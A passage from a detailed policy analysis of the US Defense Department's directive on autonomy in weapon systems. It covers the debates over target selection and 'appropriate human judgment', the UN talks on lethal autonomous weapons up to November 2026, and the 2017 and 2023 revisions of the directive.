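The 2012 directive also requires senior approval for a supervised gun defending an uncrewed boat, even if the same gun on a crewed ship would fire at the same missiles under the same supervision, because the exemption covers only "manned" platforms. Scharre confirmed in the 2023 commentary that the old rules required senior approval before the Department could put a weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel. The 2023 text removed this requirement.

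### What counts as selecting a target

The directive treats the tank missile and the radar hunter differently because a person selected the tanks but nobody selected the radar. The rules therefore depend on what counts as selecting a target. The glossary defines this as determining that a target is to be engaged, but does not explain what that determination involves.

This gap is Gubrud's main objection. Gubrud (2015) asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* what the human still has to do. The commander might make a decision, the operator might enter commands, or the system might report some targets and wait for someone to say "Go". It is also unclear whether a person can select a target by type, location or how it behaves. If a weapon reaches a group of targets and can hit only one, something has to choose which. Gubrud suspected that, with these questions open, the answers would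 become more permissive as the technology improved.

Gubrud's main example, like Saxon's, was the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. A video from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, showed it steering around unexpected threats and picking one ship out of an enemy fleet without contact with a human decision maker. In December 2013 Gubrud asked officials at a Pentagon robotics competition near Miami whether the missile was an autonomous weapon, and they did not answer. John Markoff of the New York Times later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous, which exempted it from senior approval. Gubrud could not tell what more the missile would have to do to lose the exemption.

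Gubrud also worried about weapons that do everything except make the final choice, which the directive allows as semi-autonomous. In the 2013 article, he argued that making such a system fully autonomous would require at most a trivial modification, perhaps only a hack. He wrote that at least three companies were already selling weapons of this kind.

Scharre, who had led the drafting, and Horowitz answered objections of this kind over several months. In *Are “precision-guided munitions” really “killer robots”?*, Horowitz and Scharre (2014) rejected the idea that existing guided weapons are “killer robots”. Gubrud published a reply two weeks later, and Horowitz and Scharre took up the dispute again in a 2015 paper for CNAS.

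The best argument in that paper is a practical one, drawn from its contrast between the HARM and the Harpy. A missile that can stay in the air only briefly is useless unless whoever fires it already has a specific target in mind. Scharre and Horowitz also suggested clearer names, "human-targeted" for weapons whose targets a person chooses and "self-targeted" for weapons that choose their own.

Scharre had also considered reserving the word "autonomous" for machines with more complex reasoning, as some groups wanted. In *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, a second 2014 article for Just Security, he conceded that complexity matters, because people find it harder to predict how a complicated machine will fail. But he argued that a definition based on complexity would keep changing as people's idea of a clever machine changed, and the military could give up control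 over decisions without noticing. Simple machines can also be dangerous, as the Patriot shootdowns in 2003 showed.

Gubrud was not persuaded, writing that if all that matters is that a human nominated the target, even the Terminator might count as semi-autonomous. He also thought it misleading to reserve the word "decision" for people. An anti-ship missile approaching an unknown ship compares its sensor readings with a database and calculates how well they match. Its designers have to set the threshold for attacking below complete certainty, or the missile would never hit anything. A person may have selected a particular ship, but the missile still has to decide whether the ship in front of it is that one.

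The argument from short flight times works well for most missiles in service, but it gets weaker as missiles fly farther and search for longer. The 2012 definition sets no limit on either. Its phrase "maximize the probability" also sets no minimum for how likely the weapon must be to hit only what the operator chose. A missile with a short flight and a narrow view easily fits the definition, but one that searches for a fleet over the horizon might fit too, and no clause marks where it would stop fitting. A 2026 article on Just Security still questioned whether the definitions could cover different kinds of target groups and new uses of AI.

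Human Rights Watch misstated the directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons in 2013, when it described them as engaging specific targets "or types of targets" selected by an operator. The directive's phrase is "specific target groups", which is much narrower. If selecting a type of target were enough, the Harpy would be semi-autonomous, since the person who launches it has chosen to attack radars.

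Gubrud proposed a simpler test, under which a weapon is autonomous if it completes an attack without further human intervention. He acknowledged that this would make most homing missiles autonomous, so a treaty would need a list of permitted weapons. He would allow automated defences against incoming munitions, with restrictions, and ban weapons that search for their targets, such as the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. His test removes the argument over target selection, but the same disagreement would return when governments negotiated the list. Its advantage is that supporters of a new missile would have to argue publicly for an exception, whereas under the directive they only have to satisfy themselves that it is semi-autonomous.

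Under the 2012 rules, the people developing a weapon were the first to judge whether it needed senior approval. The heads of the services and other agencies had to submit for review any weapon that fell outside the exemptions. But according to Scharre's 2023 commentary, the purchasing process did not require anyone to ask whether a weapon needed the review, and it was unclear which office should receive a request. A programme manager who believed that a missile was semi-autonomous could carry on without anyone checking whether that was correct.

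### What is publicly known about actual reviews

In March 2019, when the procedure was more than six years old, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet "been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense said this could mean either that no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the potential to kill, or that any that did had received a waiver.

Other explanations are plausible. Even in 2023 the most advanced American projects, such as the Navy's uncrewed Sea Hunter ship, were still experimental and had not reached the first approval. Classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous, as the Pentagon did with the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, also avoids the review.

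The military may not have wanted many such weapons. Scharre argued in 2014 that commanders usually prefer a weapon they can stay in contact with, because it is less likely to hit the wrong thing or miss. Navy officers had told him that the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile left service partly because ships rarely knew where to fire it. If they had known, they could have used an ordinary homing missile. A newer version of LOCAAS, the small weapon the Department had declined to field, kept a human in the loop.

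Officials have disclosed even less since the 2023 revision. When campaigners asked about past reviews at a briefing on 30 January 2023, the Pentagon said it could not comment on specific weapons, according to Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of similar replies. A spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon or say whether silence was now official policy.

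At a conference in August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that "we have started that process", but could not say much because the details were "not unclassified". This suggests that at least one weapon was under review by then, but the official named none and may have meant only that the Pentagon had begun deciding which weapons needed review.

The Congressional Research Service reports that, as of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Congress's defence committees may know more from the yearly reports and waiver notices that the law now requires.

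## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", although the central rule depends on those words. Most of the official explanation comes from Geneva, where governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that bans or limits particular kinds of arms. The fullest explanation is the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper that American diplomats submitted that August. It is weak evidence of what the drafters had in mind because it came nearly six years after the directive, but it is better evidence of how the Department reads its own rule because later American statements repeat it.

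### Who judges, over what and when

The rule names both commanders and operators, and in the American account commanders do most of the judging. They decide whether a target is lawful and whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. An operator may do little more than launch the weapon. Engineers are in neither group, though *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists designers, developers and officials who authorise purchases among the people responsible for their own decisions under the law of war.

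The rule requires that weapons "be designed to allow" people to exercise judgment, so a weapon can comply even if its operator exercises none on a particular occasion. Under other provisions, the services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgment, and commanders must use each weapon in keeping with its design, testing and approval.

"Over the use of force" covers much more than a single shot. The Congressional Research Service explains it as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why the military will use a weapon, and adds that this does not mean manual control. In 2018 the United States more bluntly called the rule "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make 'decisions'" about targeting. The phrase does not require a human in the loop, though some people read it that way.

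The working paper gives two examples of human judgment exercised before a weapon acts. A commander might confine an autonomous weapon to the grounds of an enemy headquarters. The whole complex is a lawful target, as it would be for artillery, so the weapon does not have to tell one building from another. Or designers might build a sensor that responds only to signals civilian objects rarely emit, such as those of a military radar. This second weapon would be much like the Harpy, which would need the three senior officials' approval under the directive. So in the American view, a weapon can allow appropriate human judgment and still need that approval.

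A commander's judgment can also be out of date by the time a weapon strikes. If the two sides agree a ceasefire after the commander authorises an attack but before the weapon strikes, the strike counts as an "unintended engagement" even though it hits the authorised target. The United States used this example to explain the directive's rule that an attack must keep to the time frame the commander intended.

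The chair of the Geneva talks had divided the contact between people and weapons into four stages, which the American delegation adopted. The directive's requirements fit these stages roughly as follows.

| Stage | Who exercises judgment | What the directive asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Engineers and programme officials | A design that leaves room for human judgment, with displays that trained operators can understand |
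| Testing and review | Testers, lawyers and senior officials | Realistic tests, a legal review and, for novel weapons, senior approval |
| Deployment and command | The services and commanders | Trained and certified operators, and use only within the weapon's approved role |
| Use and abort | Commanders and operators | Care and compliance with the law of war, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off |

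The delegation cited studies of the accidental Patriot shootdowns when it explained the training rules. It said such failures often result from operator error that better training could prevent. This officially links the rules to the shootdowns, though only in hindsight.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

In its paper, the United States described "appropriate" as "a flexible term" because "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of war, the place and even the function within a single weapon. Some functions may be better left to a computer. Less human involvement may be more appropriate for systems such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. The United States expected such cases to become more common as engineers improve the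 technology.

Six years later, under a different president, the United States repeated these passages almost word for word in a submission to the UN Secretary-General. This interpretation is therefore settled policy, and it allows the human role to shrink.

The paper gives officials questions to ask about a new weapon, based on the principles of the law of war: whether military necessity justifies it, and whether it would reduce unnecessary suffering or help to tell civilians from combatants. These are sensible questions, but none addresses how much a person has to do. The paper does describe one way of falling short, in which an operator "reflexively" presses a button to approve whatever the machine recommends and exercises "little, if any, judgment". Even that might be enough where little judgment is appropriate.

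### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the rival phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, the year after the directive, so the directive's drafters weren't rejecting that phrase when they wrote "judgment". American objections to it came later.

Campaigners have never settled on one definition of meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found, asked states to define autonomous weapons as those that operate without such control in their "critical functions" of identifying, selecting and applying force to targets. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, by the roboticist Sharkey (2018), offered a scale of levels of control, adapted from research on how people supervise machines, and a primer on the psychology of human reasoning. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation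 on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asks for a ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, and treats the substance as more important than the term. It also asks that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for it. These four qualities are probably the closest the campaign has come to a test that an engineer could apply.

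Some governments adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". In August 2018, at the session where the United States presented its paper, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure such control over the critical functions of autonomous weapons. Not every government that uses the phrase has supported a treaty. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, quotes a British defence policy that promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". But at a meeting in April 2018, Britain, France, Israel, Russia and the United States explicitly rejected negotiating new law, according to Stop Killer Robots (2018). China told the campaign at that meeting that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development or production.

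### The American case against "control"

The American objection is that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still judge badly, or not judge at all. Automation can also help people judge well, since an operator freed from basic tasks has more time to understand the wider situation. Taking control away from a person can even serve that person's intentions. For example, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground, then hands it back to the pilot.

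The United States also argued that guided weapons have given states more control over force. A soldier who fires a Javelin missile cannot steer it, but it is much more likely to hit the chosen tank than an unguided rocket. The delegation added that earlier agreements under the convention aimed to protect civilians, and that control is "not, and should not be, an end in itself". It also thought that an international standard for how people and machines interact would soon be obsolete.

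The point about the button-presser is right, but it applies to a kind of control that few campaigners defend. They added the word "meaningful" largely to rule out such an operator. The problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it threatens judgment as much as control. The collision example is also limited, because every pilot wants to miss the ground and designers could settle the question in advance, whereas two competent officers may disagree about whether to attack a particular building.

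The argument from guided weapons also fits poorly with the directive's own categories. The delegation listed the HARM missile among weapons that sense "categories of targets" and home in on them, and said that a projectile that "selects" a target programmed into it involves no delegation of decisions to machines. But Scharre and Horowitz used the HARM as their standard example of a weapon whose user already knows which radar to hit. If attacking a programmed category involves no delegation, it is hard to see why the Harpy should be treated differently.

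The Americans have a better case on obsolescence, because a treaty that fixed the technical details of a good display would be hard to amend, while the Department can rewrite a directive at any time. Campaigners dislike the directive because it can be changed so easily.

### The campaigners' case against "judgment"

In its review of the 2012 text, Human Rights Watch welcomed the directive's emphasis on human judgment but asked what an "appropriate level" was, and whether a single operator could manage a dozen weapons that pick their own targets and still meet the standard. The organisation accepted that a precise definition was difficult at that stage, but thought the Department would need one if it wanted more autonomy. The 2018 paper took the opposite position, that no fixed level exists.

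The standard sets no minimum, so it is hard to fail, and because the Department does not discuss its reviews, outsiders can't tell whether the standard has ever changed a design. The Department also writes the rule, applies it and can waive the senior review. Human Rights Watch called the arrangement voluntary self-restraint and doubted that it would last if other countries began to field fully autonomous weapons. Saxon's chapter *A human touch* similarly argues that as weapons get faster, military advantage will favour leaving more to the machine, until the standard becomes "ineffective and irrelevant".

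The Department could answer that the law of war sets the minimum, through the legal review that no official can waive. This is a good answer on harm to civilians, but it leaves open how much a person must decide. The United States holds that the law does not regulate that separately.

Still, the law as American officials describe it implies limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon may operate, although the officials do not admit this and the directive's phrase mentions neither limit. In the United States' commentaries, a commander who uses a weapon that chooses its own targets must weigh the expected harm to civilians. The relevant information includes whether civilians will be in the area while the weapon operates, how well it recognises military targets, and how many such targets it is likely to find there. No commander can estimate the harm if nothing limits where the weapon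 goes or how long it operates.

Responsibility is the other main dispute. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. The United States replies that people are responsible for their decisions to use force, whatever the weapon, because machines are not "intervening moral agents". As a statement of law this is hard to dispute. But the United States adds in its commentaries that accidental harm to civilians from a malfunction is not in itself a violation of the law of war. If a well-tested weapon does something nobody foresaw, the commander may be responsible for using it without having broken any rule. Campaigners worry most about that case, and insisting that humans are always responsible doesn't resolve it.

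### A ship under missile attack

Suppose twenty missiles are flying at a destroyer and the first will arrive in a minute. If an operator had to approve every shot, the crew would have about three seconds for each missile, and less if some shots missed and had to be repeated. The operator would press the button as fast as targets appeared. The crew would have formal control but exercise almost no judgment, as the American paper warns.

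Under the directive, people exercise judgment before the attack. Engineers decide which speeds and flight paths mark an object as a threat, and testers check how often the system misidentifies one. The captain decides that an attack is likely, looks at what else is in the sky and switches on the automatic mode. During the attack the crew can stop the system, though they probably won't have time to catch an individual mistake.

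In 2023 the United States and six allies, including Britain, Japan and Australia, proposed a legal test that applies here. According to the United States, people may rely on a machine to choose targets if they do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the machine is likely to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. The destroyer's crew easily passes the test on all three factors.

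The campaign's 2018 definition has more difficulty with the ship's system. In automatic mode the system identifies, selects and fires at targets by itself, so on a literal reading it lacks human control in every critical function. Human Rights Watch avoids that result by classing such defences, which it says carry out "a pre-programmed sequence of operations or moves in a structured environment", as automatic. Most people would probably agree with the outcome, but the exemption serves the same purpose as the word "appropriate", and it depends on a distinction between automatic and autonomous machines that Scharre had good reason to distrust.

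The standards would have different effects if the captain left the automatic mode on for a week in a strait beneath a busy airline route. Under a rule that limits where and for how long a weapon may choose its own targets, somebody would have to ask whether a week was too long, but the directive's phrase does not require that question. Senior review probably would not catch the problem either, because supervised defences on crewed ships are exempt from it. The crew would have to rely on the captain's judgment and the general law of war, which may well be enough on a well-run ship.

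### From the 2019 principles to a joint phrase

The Geneva talks became a Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. The group works by consensus, so neither side could impose its term. In 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, which the convention's members endorsed, but none of those on the human role made either phrase its standard. One says that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another says that the interaction between people and machines may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and that its quality and extent should depend on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. A third calls for "a responsible chain of human command and control", which uses "control" in its ordinary military sense.

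The second of these is close to the American interpretation, since it is flexible and covers the whole life of the weapon. The United States then proposed adding the directive's provisions on testing, training and displays to it, partly in the same words. The principle's wording did not necessarily come from the directive, since the chair's four stages suggest the same idea.

From 2024 the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, worked on a draft known as the rolling text, and a joint phrase appeared in it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to make sure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. It lists measures that states should take:

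- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethics;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or neutralise itself;
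- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

These measures suit a ship's defences better than either slogan. The system attacks only incoming missiles, close to the ship, while the raid lasts, and the crew can turn it off. The draft's definition covers such a system because it includes weapons whose target parameters are set in advance, although the drafters left room to exclude certain types later. In the Netherlands' briefing on the talks, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the chair listed the treatment of existing defensive systems among the controversial points.

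The directive visibly influenced this draft. The draft's section on accountability aims to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", a term from the directive, and calls for understandable interfaces, guidance and training. All three closely follow the 2023 proposal by the United States and its six partners, and the directive had required them since 2012. The draft's limits on duration, area and number of attacks are closer to what campaigners wanted.

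Campaigners lost ground on how binding the phrase would be. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft prohibited using autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The December 2025 version says only that such judgement and control "is needed" and that states "should" ensure it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair had also moved the idea from the section on existing law to the one on new duties for autonomous weapons. Existing law already binds every state that fights a war, but a state can decline a new duty. The wording about predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable effects also disappeared.

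Meanwhile more governments were ready to negotiate. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), delivered for 39 members of the convention and three observer states, called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument and noted "growing convergence" around the joint phrase. The statement does not mention meaningful human control, although The Cove reports that these 42 states advocate it. The signatories included Germany, Pakistan and France, which had rejected talks on new law seven years earlier. The United States, Russia, China, Israel and Britain did not sign.

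Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 76 states had backed negotiations based on the text by September 2026, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority of them. The organisation, which monitors the talks for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, also counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument of some kind. Neither figure measures support for a particular definition of the human role.

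### The cuts of September and November 2026

The expert group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The 76 states had endorsed earlier versions of the text, and the group adopted a weaker one. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, cites anonymous sources who said American and Russian diplomats heavily revised the text in the final 15 hours and deleted a requirement to operate the weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner. IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026) adds that they removed human review of targets selected by AI.

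The second cut probably refers to the passage on legal assessment by a human and due regard for ethics. The first is puzzling, since the December 2025 draft had already dropped "predictable" and "reliable". Either the words were restored during 2026 or the press accounts combine two rounds of cuts. If the accounts are right, the American position is hard to reconcile with the directive, which requires weapons to function as anticipated and people to understand how they work. The simplest explanation is that the United States accepts such requirements in a policy it can rewrite but resists them in an international text. In 2024 it had said that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument, and that states should first clarify how existing law applies.

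Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the group's final report understated the progress made but was still enough to start negotiations. The decision fell to the convention's review conference in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed the idea of a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday, the instrument described in the draft would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary", which is close to what the United States had long argued.

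At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen still included negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold blames both countries in his headline, but the objections he describes from that night are Russian.

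On 21 November, states agreed to develop an instrument by 2028 but did not decide whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control" out of the final text.

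## How the directive was revised, 2017 to 2026

The Department has revised the directive twice since 2012. The May 2017 revision was almost entirely clerical, but the January 2023 rewrite changed which weapons need senior approval. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September, and the Department does not appear to have published a new text by early December.

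### The 2017 change

The Department of Defense issued Change 1 on 8 May 2017, describing the edits as "administrative" updates to organisational titles and references. The revision updated citations, for example replacing a 2002 directive on information assurance with a 2014 instruction on cybersecurity, but it changed no office titles. The rules on weapons, the reviewers' checklists and the definitions remained word for word the same as in 2012.

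One edit in the 2017 version went beyond updating references and removed the expiry date that the Department of Defense had written into the 2012 text. The likely reason is a change in the Pentagon's general rules. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5025.01* (2014), which governs documents of this kind, had set a ten-year expiry date for any published after March 2012, but a marked-up copy from October 2014 appears to strike that sentence out. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) describes the 2017 version as valid for another five years, but the text sets no such limit.

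The directive still had a softer deadline. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the Department must reissue, update or cancel every directive once it is ten years old, and that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the new release. The 2012 text turned ten in November 2022, so the replacement came out about two months late.

### What the 2023 text changed

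Horowitz led the revision as director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. Before it was finished, he suggested that major changes were unlikely. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* welcomed this because the existing policy already accepted missile defences and let officials consider new kinds of autonomous weapon if a proposal could clear a high bar. After the release, Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) quoted him as saying that one aim was to clarify the language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand it the same way.

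The table compares the two texts. The 2012 column also describes the 2017 version, except in the row on expiry.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Lapses on 21 November 2022 unless officials renew it within five years (removed in 2017) | No expiry date |
| Central rule | Weapons "shall" allow appropriate levels of human judgment | Weapons "will" allow them |
| Approval before development | Under secretaries for policy and acquisition, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and research, and the Vice Chairman |
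| Approval before fielding | The same three officials | Under secretaries for policy and acquisition, and the Vice Chairman |
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt from senior approval | Exempt only if they have no mode meant to work autonomously |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not start selecting its own targets | No separate rule; the condition on modes covers the case |
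| Name for supervised weapons | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Supervised defence of bases and crewed vehicles | Exempt if the weapon is at the base or on the vehicle | Also exempt if it protects them from elsewhere through a network |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | Needs senior approval | Exempt if the weapon attacks only equipment |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group; a class or type of target does not qualify |
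| Limits on each attack | Time | Time, area and other operating constraints |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| AI | No mention | Must follow the Department's AI Ethical Principles |
| Help in classifying a weapon | None | A flowchart and a standing working group |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No exception for the legal review, though other provisions require one |

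Some of these changes are smaller than they look. The Department of Defense still defines an operator as a person, as it did in 2012, so "operator-supervised" does not allow a machine to do the supervising. The reviewers changed mainly because the old acquisition post had been abolished and its work split between two under secretaries. The change from "shall" to "will" troubled Human Rights Watch, since lawyers read "shall" as an obligation. An official told the organisation that the Department was following its style guide, which does tell writers not to use "shall".

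### Weapons that changed sides

The 2023 revision changes the result for only one of the cases worked through under the 2012 rules. The supervised gun on an uncrewed boat no longer needs senior approval, because the Department added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend "remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels" against equipment. The ship's gun, the missile aimed at a tank formation and the jammer remain exempt, and the Harpy and the gun that selects people still need approval.

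Scharre had explained that the old rule kept people beside the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. The supervisor of an uncrewed boat depends instead on a radio link that an enemy can jam. A gun that kept firing without the link would arguably no longer be supervised, because the definition requires that operators be able to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. But the 2023 text has no rule on what the gun should do when the link fails.

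The new exemption is also broader than the one for crewed ships. On a crewed ship, the weapon must be for "local defense" against attacks that are fast or large enough to overwhelm people. The clause on uncrewed vessels has neither condition. Under a literal reading, a supervised gun on an uncrewed boat could fire at a single slow patrol boat in self-defense without senior approval, while a crewed ship would need approval to use the same gun that way. The difference has no obvious purpose and may be a drafting accident.

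Just Security mentions a real example, Project Whiplash, which is a reported effort to build autonomous armed jet skis. A jet ski that fired only to protect itself, under supervision, could skip the review, but one that sought out enemy boats could not. The two missions could be hard to tell apart for a small armed craft sent towards an enemy coast.

The clause on networks loosens the old rule in a similar way. A launcher can now stand some distance from the base or ship it protects and fire using data sent from elsewhere. This suits modern air defence, where the best sensor and the best launcher are often in different places, but the people in danger may have no way to reach the weapon.

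The 2023 text is stricter in another respect. Under the 2012 rules, a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes was exempt if the military intended to use only the semi-autonomous one. Intent still counts, but a weapon with both modes now needs approval if officials intend to use the autonomous one outside the exempt classes. For example, a service could treat Anduril's Altius drone as semi-autonomous if operators decided on each attack. If the service also planned to use the drone to hunt vehicles in a supervised mode, which the company has marketed, according to Just Security, it would first need the senior officials' approval.

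### Target groups and lost links

The most useful new definition is that of a "specific target group". Mark Gubrud had asked in 2015 whether a person could select a target merely by choosing its type. Under the 2023 text, choosing a type is not enough. A group can be a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla, but not a general class of target or even one model of tank. A commander who tells a drone to destroy any tank of a certain model has therefore not selected its targets, and the drone is autonomous. This also confirms Scharre and Horowitz's view of the Harpy, which they had based on the purpose of the 2012 definition because its wording did not address the question.

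The revised text from Horowitz's office keeps the old definition of an autonomous weapon instead of adopting the tighter one that Horowitz and Scharre had once proposed. It also defines "target group", which achieves part of the same purpose with less disruption, because every policy and treaty proposal that borrowed the old definition still matches the directive.

In 2023 the Department also changed its 2012 definition of target selection from the "determination" that a target is to be engaged to the "identification" of a target for engagement. This may be only an edit, but "determination" suggests a decision to attack, whereas software can identify a tank without deciding anything. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still allows the machine to identify "potential targets" for its operator. A drone that shows its operator one tank and waits for approval comes close to both selecting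 a target and identifying a potential one, and the operator's approval is what keeps it semi-autonomous.

The revised directive no longer has a separate sentence on lost communications. A drone that began choosing targets when its link failed would now have an autonomous mode, so it would lose the exemption and need review by the senior officials. The outcome for the drone is the same under both versions. The new condition covers more, because it also applies to missiles and to weapons on crewed aircraft. But an engineer could follow the old sentence without working out what counts as a mode.

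### Principles, paperwork and testing

The 2023 text reproduces the five AI Ethical Principles that the Secretary of Defense had adopted in February 2020 and requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them. Senior reviewers must check this at both stages. The requirement covers only weapons that use AI. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, a Pentagon news release (Garamone, 2023), quotes an official who pointed out that not all autonomous weapons will use AI, though it will probably play a growing part. For example, a gun that fires at anything above a certain speed on a certain path can be fully autonomous without AI.

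Other additions apply to every weapon that the directive covers. The relevant staff must be able to understand, audit and explain the weapon's technology and data sources. Its display should make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. Before development, reviewers must check that the design and the plan for its use account for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, tests must show that technicians can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

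The flowchart presents the exemptions as questions. A programme office asks whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or it is only semi-autonomous, then whether it defends crewed or uncrewed vehicles under supervision, and then whether it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. If any answer is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary purchasing process. If every answer is no, it goes to the senior officials, and if they refuse approval, the chart's instruction is not to develop or field it.

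Requests for senior review now go to the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) presented the new working group as a way to make these reviews easier. The under secretary for policy chooses the group's chair, and its members come from the research and acquisition offices, the General Counsel, the testing office, the Pentagon's AI office and several parts of the Joint Staff. All must be government employees or serving military personnel. The group's role is advisory, and it tells a service whether a weapon needs review only when the service asks.

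Under the 2012 rules, nobody checked how a programme classified its own weapon. The best remedy is probably a less visible clause on record-keeping. The under secretary for acquisition must now ensure that purchasing rules require a written record of why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. The programme still classifies its own weapon, but others can later check its reasoning. The glossary also defines "fielding" as any operational use, including the use of prototypes, so the rules cover an experimental weapon rushed to a war zone.

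The testing rules became broader and more flexible. The 2023 text adds monitoring after a weapon enters service, and requires a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. These additions suit software that engineers retrain often. The 2012 text required separate tests for each new or revised operating state, but since 2023 those tests have depended on instructions from the director of operational testing and need only be "appropriate and tailored", so an office with little time could do much less testing and still comply.

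### The waiver and the legal review

The 2023 waiver clause requires only "urgent military need", while the 2012 text required "urgent military operational need". Any one of four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary for the waiver. The clause also omits the 2012 wording that protected the legal review from being waived.

A weapon with a waiver would still need legal review. A separate paragraph of the 2023 text requires the military services to have lawyers examine every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify, and the waiver clause does not apply to that paragraph. The drafters may therefore have thought the old exception redundant.

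The waiver can remove the senior officials' duty to verify that the review has taken place. It might also remove the General Counsel from the process, because the text gives that office a part in reviewing weapons that a service submits for senior approval, and a service with a waiver might never submit one. The only lawyers reviewing the weapon would then be the buying service's own, who may do the job well but work for the organisation that wants the weapon quickly.

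### Horowitz and Human Rights Watch

Horowitz described the revision to reporters as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", and Human Rights Watch agreed that the Department had not radically changed its policy. Horowitz thought the 2012 policy was sound and wanted it to be better understood, but Human Rights Watch thought it was inadequate and that ten years of diplomacy had had little effect on it.

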